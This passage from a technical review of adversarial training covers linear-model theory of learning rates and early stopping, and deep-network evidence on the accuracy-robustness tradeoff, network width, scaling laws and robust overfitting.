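| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

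The first row gives the optimal predictor from the analysis with unlimited data. At ε = 0.5 this predictor is θ₀, but any positive learning rate leaves some ridge penalty and some standard risk. At ε = 1, the penalty has its optimal value at every learning rate, and the extra risk comes only from fluctuations. A learning rate above 0.2 then makes the model less robust in the long run than one that ignores its input. Ordinary noiseless least squares would converge to the true weights at every rate in the table.

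Sabelli describes the limiting weights as the ridge solution (Σ + λ_eff·I)⁻¹Σθ₀. In high dimensions this is accurate along any single direction, because the random part of each weight is tiny, but the random parts add up over d directions. At ε = 1 and η = 1, the ridge solution is θ₀/2, which has a squared length of 0.25, while the SGD weights have a squared length of 0.50. The full weight vector approaches the ridge solution only as the learning rate goes to zero.

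### Choosing the learning rate at each step

If no constant rate works, how should the rate change? Sabelli analyzes two greedy rules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance from θ* as much as possible at the next step. The rate of change above is quadratic in η, so its minimum lies halfway between zero and the largest η that still brings progress:

η_Polyak = ⟨G, θ − θ*⟩ / ((Tr(Σ)/d)·(robust risk))

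This goes to zero near θ*, as it has to. Exact line search instead reduces the robust risk as much as possible at the next step. Its learning rate is

η_line = ‖G‖₂² / ((robust risk/d)·(1 + cεq)·(Tr(Σ²) + λ_eff·Tr(Σ)))

The two rules agree if all directions have equal variance and the current penalty λ_eff equals its value at θ*. Sabelli writes their ratio as a product of two factors, one for each condition that can fail.

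Unequal variances tend to make line search too cautious. Noise in a high-variance direction raises the risk a lot, so the rule keeps the learning rate low, even when most of the remaining error lies in low-variance directions that need large steps. Suppose the average variance is 1, and let v be the average variance of the directions that contain the remaining error, weighted by their share of it. The corresponding factor is

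(v + λ_eff)/(Tr(Σ²)/d + λ_eff)

In Sabelli's strongly uneven example, Tr(Σ²)/d is 5.25. With v = 0.5, the factor comparing line search with the Polyak rule is 0.10 without a penalty, 0.24 at λ_eff = 1 and 0.69 at λ_eff = 10. A stronger attack brings the two rules closer together because it adds the same curvature in every direction. For small budgets, the penalty fades near the optimum and line search can be much slower, as in ordinary least squares. If the remaining error lies mostly in high-variance directions, line search can take larger steps than the Polyak rule.

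Neither rule can be used as it stands, because both require knowing the true weights or the input distribution. The main theorem also assumes a learning rate set in advance, although simulations of both rules agree with the equations.

### Stopping ordinary training early

A model can also become more robust without seeing any attacks during training, if ordinary gradient descent starts from zero and stops early. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study the whole path of gradient descent with unlimited data, measuring risks against the noise-free output. With very small steps, the weights after time t are

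θ(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))·θ₀

After training for time t, the model has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−tv) of the true weight in a direction of variance v. Stopping at time t is close to ridge regression with penalty 1/t. At t = 10, early stopping recovers almost all of the weight for v = 1 and 9.5% for v = 0.01, while ridge regression recovers 91% and 9%.

For ℓ2 attacks, the path always contains a predictor whose robust risk is at most 1.69 times the minimum. If all variances are equal, the path is a straight line from zero to θ₀ and contains the optimal predictor. For ε = 1 and unit variances, the best time to stop is t = log 2 ≈ 0.69, when the weights reach the optimal θ₀/2.

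Under other attacks, every point on the path can be far from optimal. Scetbon and Dohmatob consider two independent inputs of unit variance with true weights 1/√M and 1. The attacker can move the first input √M times as far as before and the second only 1/√M times as far. For M = 100 and a budget of 1, the lowest robust risk on the path is 0.91, but setting the first weight to zero and keeping the second at 1 gives 0.04. Gradient descent cannot reach this solution because it learns both weights at the same relative speed.

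For attacks that limit a weighted Euclidean length, rescaling the inputs to match the attack restores the factor of 1.69. This rescaling amounts to using a different learning rate for each feature. For ℓp attacks on uncorrelated inputs, a suitable rescaling comes within a factor of 1.12, but it is harder to find because it can depend on the true weights.

The evidence for finite data comes from simulations. Donhauser and colleagues found that early stopping helped about as much as a ridge penalty on noiseless data, but they left a proof for future work. Peng and Yang's numerical results suggest stopping considerably before standard risk reaches its minimum.

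### Reusing the training data

In streaming SGD, each sample is new to the model when it arrives, so its expected loss equals the current test risk. Sabelli's theory therefore cannot describe overfitting from repeated passes over the same data, including the robust overfitting seen in deep networks.

A single pass also extracts less information. In ordinary noiseless least squares with independent unit-variance inputs, the best constant learning rate is η = 1, and the standard risk falls like exp(−t). At t = 2, or two samples per dimension, 14% of the signal's variance remains unexplained, but solving the least-squares problem on the same samples recovers the true weights exactly.

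The paths on a fixed data set can look quite different. Xing and colleagues studied gradient descent as d/n goes to infinity. When started from zero, adversarial training stays close to the path of ordinary training and brings the training loss under attack almost to zero, but the error on new data remains high. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* reports experiments with 60 samples and 200 features in which the training error dropped abruptly as the attack budget decreased, but gradually as the ridge penalty decreased.

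For classification with repeated passes, there is a bound on the speed of training. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that after t full gradient steps with a small enough learning rate η, the attacked training loss exceeds that of any fixed weight vector θ by at most ‖θ‖₂²/(2ηt). Suppose some vector of length 1 classifies every attacked training input with a margin of at least M. Multiplying it by log(t)/M makes its logistic loss at most 1/t, so the loss after t steps is at most

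1/t + (log t)²/(2ηM²t)

A larger budget reduces the margin M and so weakens this guarantee. Halving M multiplies the second term by four. The guarantee is an upper bound on the training loss and does not give the test error during training. Sabelli notes that exact equations for SGD with repeated passes exist for ordinary training, but Sabelli's extension to adversarial losses covers only the streaming case.

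## Deep networks: the cost in accuracy and the effect of more data

In linear regression, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy when data are plentiful and can raise it when data are scarce. Researchers had seen both effects in image classifiers before anyone derived the exact formulas. They usually attack these deep networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back if the perturbation leaves the allowed set. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so robust accuracy measured with it may be too high.

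### Accuracy falls as the budget grows

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained a residual network, a standard image architecture, against PGD attacks. The table shows their results with the same attack budget in training and testing, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

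| Attack | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 92.2% | | |
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.08 | 91.8% | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| ℓ2 | 0.31 | 88.4% | 68.7% | 8.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.25 | 75.8% | 39.8% | 3.3% |

Training with the smallest ℓ2 budget lowers standard accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while a budget four times as large lowers it by 3.8. Small budgets also have little effect on standard performance in regression with unlimited data. For ℓ∞ attacks, the effect is closer to proportional to the budget.

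Training on half clean and half attacked images gave an intermediate result, raising standard accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% and lowering robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy much less, from 99.3% to 97.4% for a simple convolutional network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

The loss in standard accuracy also depends on the architecture. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives results for four architectures on ImageNet100, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. With budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, the standard accuracy of a ResNet-50 was 79.0%, 79.3%, 77.2%, 74.3% and 69.9%. At the largest budget, a DenseNet-161 lost 7 points and a VGG-16 lost 16.

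### An explanation from 2018

Tsipras and colleagues explained this tradeoff with a simple model. The first coordinate of the input equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√d. Each of these weak coordinates predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the mean of every weak coordinate, so that they all correlate with the wrong label, while barely changing the first coordinate.

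They prove that, at this budget, any classifier that misclassifies a fraction δ of unperturbed inputs has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a standard accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%. The result assumes unlimited data and applies to any classifier, including deep networks.

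They checked the mechanism with a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7. After ℓ∞-adversarial training with a budget of 0.2, the classifier gave zero weight to every pixel whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. Two years later, Dobriban and colleagues derived the best linear classifier for the Gaussian mixture, which does the same by soft-thresholding the class mean. Adversarial training raised the accuracy under attack from 15% to 75%. The paper gives the robust classifier's standard accuracy as 70%, which must be a misprint, since an attack cannot raise accuracy.

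### The cost in the best models

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced a training method called TRADES. The method splits the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, as in the linear theory, and gives each its own term in the training loss. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. The user adjusts the tradeoff by choosing the second term's weight, β.

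Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using ten PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% |
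| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Raising β from 3 to 6 in TRADES improves robustness but lowers accuracy. But TRADES with β = 3 is both more accurate and more robust than plain adversarial training, so some of what plain adversarial training loses is due to the method.

The best models have since improved much. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models for the same tasks. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the average loss of standard accuracy over all robust models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

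| Data and attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

All four models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. The two CIFAR-10 rows fit the prediction that larger perturbation budgets reduce accuracy more. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7 on these images, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model usually has a stronger architecture.

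The best CIFAR-10 model has 14 points more standard accuracy and 33 points more robust accuracy than the 2018 network of Tsipras and colleagues at the same ℓ∞ budget. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of the robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Changing the training method alone can still help. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the standard accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

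In the terms of the linear theory, these networks were not on the Pareto frontier, so they could improve on both measures at once. We cannot infer from this progress where the frontier is, or whether a single classifier is best on both measures.

### Does the tradeoff come from the data or from training?

Yang and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy comes from training. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On MNIST it was 0.737, compared with a budget of 0.1. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, it was 0.094, three times the budget of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were similar.

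They then prove that a perfect classifier exists when the classes are separated. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. An unperturbed input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r leaves it closer to its own class, so the classifier makes no mistakes with or without such an attack. The model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't satisfy this condition because its Gaussian coordinates let the classes overlap.

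The theorem is correct, but the measurements do not show that it applies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions, but they expect close pairs from opposite classes to be too rare to matter. However, random points in high dimensions are far apart even when they come from overlapping classes. In 50,000 samples from the mixture of two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the size of CIFAR-10, with class means at a distance of V = 1 from the origin, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. This is more than 200 times an attack budget of 1/√d = 0.018. Yet the best possible classifier is wrong on 16% of clean inputs, and attacks of this size create a tradeoff.

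Even if real classes are separated, building the perfect classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class. The theorem doesn't establish how many training images a network would need to come close to it.

Their experiments support their view better. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a much larger gap than after ordinary training. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 93.9% there.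 So part of the lost accuracy comes from poor generalization, but these experiments leave most of the difference between TRADES and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 unexplained.

### Training with few images

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, more clearly on MNIST than on the other two datasets. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. They saw this with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

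They explain the benefit as data augmentation. Attacked images are extra training examples that train the network to ignore small changes, which helps when the original data are too few to do so. In the linear theory, the benefit instead comes from shrinking the weights.

Both this finding and the loss of accuracy on full data sets were known before the exact formulas. Javanmard and colleagues set out to explain them, as did Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi. Explaining a known result is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting a new one, since researchers can choose a model that produces the known pattern.

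Whether a linear model reproduces the reversal depends on the model and the attack. Regression reproduces it with ℓ2 attacks, and so does the Gaussian mixture with ℓ∞ attacks. But with ℓ2 attacks on the mixture, adversarial training never lowers standard accuracy at the sample ratios that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot, whereas the networks lost accuracy under ℓ2 training too. A mixture with equal variance in every direction therefore leaves out something that matters in real images, perhaps the fragile low-variance directions that cause a lasting loss of accuracy in the block model of Tanner and colleagues.

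### Unlabeled and generated images

If making a network robust lowers its accuracy partly because it has too little data, more images, even unlabeled ones, should reduce the drop. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training. An ordinary network first learns from the labeled images and predicts labels for the unlabeled ones. A second network then trains on both sets, with one loss term for matching the labels and another for giving the same answer under attack.

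Yang and colleagues ran a version of this method on CIFAR-10 using only labeled images, with no additional images. It reached a standard accuracy of 85.1% and a robust accuracy of 39.6% at one setting, and 83.9% and 41.8% at another. Plain adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%, so the method gained some standard accuracy but lost robustness at both settings.

Javanmard and colleagues mention the benefit of unlabeled data as another known puzzle, but their regression model cannot explain it. Its inputs are independent with known variance, so an input without an output carries no information about the true weights. The mixture model could explain it, because its inputs vary more along the line between the two class means, and this can be detected without labels. By a standard result on random matrices, the direction of greatest variance in the sample starts to align with this line once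 there are more than 1/V⁴ unlabeled inputs per dimension, or one per dimension for V = 1. A few labeled inputs are then enough to determine which end of the line belongs to which class.

About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison used data beyond the standard training set. Researchers also train on images from generative models such as diffusion models. The formulas assume independent samples from the true distribution, so adding generated images is not equivalent to raising the sample ratio α. A generator trained only on the original training images provides no further information about that distribution, but it may still help by building in useful assumptions about what images look like.

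### When adversarial training makes a model less robust

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that with few samples, adversarial training can make networks less robust, unlike in the results described so far. The paper studies directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class. A sticker on a traffic sign is one example.

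In their linear model, the first coordinate is +s or −s according to the label, and the others are standard normal noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than s, so the true label never changes. With fewer samples than dimensions, the data are separable and training leads to the robust maximum-margin classifier. Its robust error is

Φ(−(s − ε)(s − ε_test)/γ)

where γ is the largest margin with which the noise coordinates alone can separate the training data. It is roughly √(d/n) when d is much larger than n. The error increases with the training budget ε. The training attack shrinks the useful coordinate from s to s − ε, and the classifier compensates by relying more on the noise, which fits the few training samples just as well.

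In one setting, with s = 6, d = 1,000, n = 50 samples and ε_test = 4, the formula gives a robust error of about 0.3% after ordinary training and 18% after adversarial training with ε = 4. With 200 samples, the error after adversarial training falls to about 2%. Training against an ℓ2 attack would have left the classifier unchanged, as in the mixture model.

Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could black out any square of 2 × 2 pixels. At test time they tried every position of the square, so the robust errors are exact for the test images.

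| Network | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44% | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 53% | 62% | 68% |
| VGG-11 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| VGG-16 | 41% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

Adversarial training made the networks change their predictions less often under attack. For the VGG-11, the share that changed fell from 43% to 34%. But the networks made so many more mistakes on clean images that the robust error still rose. A more thorough search for the worst square during training raised it further. With enough training images, adversarial training lowered the robust error as usual.

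The same reversal appeared when a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned to distinguish water birds from land birds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3. Adversarial training reduced robustness with fewer than about 200 training images and improved it with more. With 20 images and early stopping, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

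These results are consistent with the benefit that Tsipras and colleagues found with few images, because the attacks differ. Small pixel changes spread over the whole image leave most of the evidence for its class intact, whereas a directed attack removes some of it. Here the theorem and the experiments appeared in the same paper, so the theory was not fitted to an effect that others had already reported. But the theory explains only the harm, because adversarial training in the linear model never beats ordinary training when n is below d − 1. The benefit with many images must therefore have another source.

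### What the sample ratio means for images

A linear model has as many weights as input coordinates, but a network does not, so n/d could mean several things for a network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, or about 16 images per input coordinate. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, or about 8.5 per input coordinate at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so ImageNet provides only 0.05 images per weight, which makes the network heavily overparametrized even though images are plentiful relative to input coordinates.

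A third option is to count only the directions in which images vary substantially. One common measure divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances. For inputs whose k-th direction has variance 1/k², this gives 2.5 effective dimensions, however many coordinates there are.

The direction of an effect can still be compared, because halving the number of training images for a fixed network halves the ratio under every definition. The theory can therefore be fairly tested on whether an effect reverses as the training set grows, but not on the number of images at which it reverses.

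A numerical comparison between the linear theory and deep networks would fail badly, as converting the attack budget shows. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.125 standard deviations, or 7/√d in the units of the linear theory, where ℓ∞ budgets scale as 1/√d. For a linear classifier with dense Gaussian weights on independent inputs, this attack shifts the output by more than five standard deviations and flips nearly every prediction. The best network still classifies 75% of the attacked images correctly. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, and a network can learn features that respond much less to these perturbations than a dense linear model does.

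## Deep networks: model size, overfitting and regularization

According to Hassani and Javanmard's exact formula, a random features model trained adversarially without a penalty on the weights becomes useless if it is large enough. Yet the most robust image classifiers are often very large.

### Wider networks gain accuracy and lose stability

A model classifies an image robustly if its prediction is correct and no allowed perturbation changes it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately. They defined perturbation stability as the share of test images whose predicted class the attacker cannot change, whether or not the prediction is correct. They trained 34-layer residual networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a training method whose weight β sets the penalty on predictions that change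 under attack. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Relative width | β | Standard accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With β fixed at 6, going from width 5 to width 10 raises accuracy by half a point but lowers stability by a full point, so robust accuracy does not improve. With the best β for each width, stability is 72% in all three networks, and the widest is the most robust because it is the most accurate. Results are similar for plain adversarial training. With the usual weight on the attack term, the widest network is slightly less robust than the middle one (50.1% against 50.9%), but doubling that weight makes it more robust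 (55.8% against 54.1%).

Engineers often tune the penalty on a small network and then reuse it on a large one, which hides much of the benefit of width. In random features models too, tuning the penalty removes most of the harm from size.

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theorem about networks so wide that training barely changes their features. The theorem bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by a multiple of √(width × depth). Since this is an upper bound, it allows wide networks to be less smooth but does not prove that they are. Their measurements are better evidence, because the largest input gradients they found during training were larger in wider networks.

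### Scaling the model, the data and the compute

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Among the best networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. Model size mattered more when they added a million generated images, while the choice of loss and the averaging of weights over training mattered more without them.

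Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data separately. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image only once with rare exceptions. One of their fitted laws is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E the loss that no amount of scaling removes. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. When the quality is high, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

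By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. The larger network did worse because it left less compute for data, so the result doesn't show that size itself does harm. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a standard accuracy of 93.7%.

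The fitted law assumes that adding parameters always lowers the loss, so it could not have produced a reversal. But it predicted the losses on two sets of generated images not used in the fit, which makes a strong reversal unlikely in the tested range of up to about 63 parameters per image. Showing each image once also prevents the overfitting that comes from repeated passes, so these experiments are far from the random features limit, in which the model grows without bound on a fixed training set.

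The law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best model took just over 10²¹. Extrapolating this far is uncertain, but attacks that make the original object hard to recognize could explain a ceiling. When three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network, they could not reliably recognize the original object in 727 of them, often because the attack had made the image look like another class.

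Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. As in the hidden-linear-rule model, part of the robust error on CIFAR-10 comes from attacks that change the correct label, and a larger model should not be able to remove that part.

### Why studies of size disagree

A weak attack can make a network look robust when it is not. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the contradictory claims about network size in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* and asked whether failed attacks could explain them. They trained ten widths each of two kinds of network on MNIST and a third kind on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack. They checked the PGD runs for six known signs of failure and found none. The wider networks were more robust. But they trained the networks only on unattacked images, so the result does not test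 the theory of adversarial training.

Studies also define attacks differently. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks in that average include random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions, but not a search for the worst small perturbation. Random perturbations are far weaker than the worst one of the same size, so a model can resist them and still fail against a deliberate attack.

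With text, the attacker's compute also matters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes the overall effect of scale as unresolved and warns against drawing conclusions from attacks with a fixed amount of compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a text classifier needs before a strong gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. For classifiers built on the Pythia language models, the required compute grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training, compared with ten times as much for its original training. Training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens did not reach the 10% target at any model size.

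*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of document-retrieval models followed a smooth scaling law only after adversarial training. Trends measured on ordinary models may therefore not hold for adversarially trained ones.

Whether greater width helps can depend on the error measure, even for the same networks. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues with β = 6, robust accuracy rises by almost 7 points from width 1 to width 5, but the boundary error also rises, from 28.5% to 30.0%. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern for label-preserving attacks in their latent-variable model.

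### Robust overfitting

The length of training also affects these comparisons. In ordinary deep learning, training a network until it fits its training data usually doesn't make it worse on new data. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust test error reaches a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rises, while the robust training error keeps falling.

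| Data set | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 0.5 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping avoids almost all of this loss. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop. A smaller network then reached a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% minimum during training. Early stopping also made plain adversarial training about as robust as TRADES, whose published result also came from an early checkpoint.

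Explicit penalties worked less well than early stopping. At the end of training, the best ℓ2 penalty on the network's weights gave a robust error of 55.2%, and the best ℓ1 penalty gave 53.0%. Weak penalties did not prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from fitting the data well. In linear regression, by contrast, early stopping and a ridge penalty have much the same effect.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar rise in robust error in linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but there the standard error rose too. In deep networks, robust error can rise while standard error falls. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, report that between the best checkpoint and the last, a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.4% to 41.4% while its standard accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.9%. The linear result therefore captures the danger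 of fitting attacked training data too closely, but not the accompanying improvement in standard accuracy.

Donhauser and colleagues also found that regularization helped much less against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. The smaller ℓ2 gaps in the table seem consistent with this, but the ℓ2 attacks are also weaker, and robust overfitting disappears at small budgets whatever effect the norm may have.

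Dong and colleagues attribute the dependence on the budget to label noise. An attack during training can make an image ambiguous, but the image keeps its original label with full certainty. To test this explanation, they attacked 5,000 training images once and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the attack budget was large. Adding random Gaussian noise to the images did not cause overfitting, even at a much larger budget.

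They then replaced the hard labels with softened ones, based on the predictions of a network they had already trained adversarially. With these labels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 49.1% at the best checkpoint to 48.8% at the last. This supports their explanation, though softer labels could also help by regularizing the network in other ways. Label noise is probably not the only cause of overfitting, because in the linear experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, overfitting persisted even when training attacks could not cross the true boundary.

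### Double descent in width, time and budget

In adversarially trained linear regression, the test error peaks where the model is close to fitting the training data, and a larger budget moves this peak to larger d/n. Rice and colleagues looked for a peak in deep networks by varying the width at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At the end of training, robust test error rose and then fell as width increased. The lowest error reached during training kept falling with width, so wider networks were better when training stopped at the right time.

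Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate effects, because longer training raised the robust error at every width. Dong and colleagues trained for much longer and found a second descent over training time too. The robust error of a fairly large network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small network's error fell throughout. So robust overfitting can be the rising part of a double-descent curve, but training gets past the peak only in some networks.

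The closest test of whether the peak moves with the budget is *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which kept the network width fixed and varied the budget. The paper measured variance by how much predictions differed between networks trained on separate halves of the training set. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the variance rose with the budget and then fell. It peaked near the budget at which the network could no longer fit the attacked training images, which the paper defines as a robust training error above 2%.

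Early stopping moved both this threshold and the variance peak to smaller budgets. This is good evidence that the peak follows the network's ability to fit attacked data, as in the linear theory. It also suggests that a larger budget would move the peak in the curve of error against width towards wider networks, since these can fit harder data. Rice and colleagues plotted this curve for only one budget, and plotting it for several would test the prediction directly.

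The bias rose steadily with the budget and always exceeded the variance. In linear regression with two samples per dimension, the bias also rises with the budget, but the variance only falls. That model cannot fit noisy training data even without an attack, so it is already past the threshold. Logistic regression on a mixture of Gaussians reproduces the variance peak, so the peak does not require learned features.

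### Penalties and optimizers matched to the attack

For linear classifiers, the dual norm of the weights is the natural penalty when data are scarce and attacks are strong. An optimizer can favor weights with a small dual norm even without an explicit penalty. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows how this works for ordinary training on separable data. Gradient descent leads to the classifier with the largest margin against ℓ2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient, maximizes the margin against ℓ∞ attacks. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, maximizes the margin against ℓ1 attacks.

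Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended the rule to adversarial training. In their simulations with ℓ∞ attacks and few samples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 points smaller with coordinate descent than with gradient descent. Without an attack, the two methods did about equally well. The advantage of coordinate descent can disappear when the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse.

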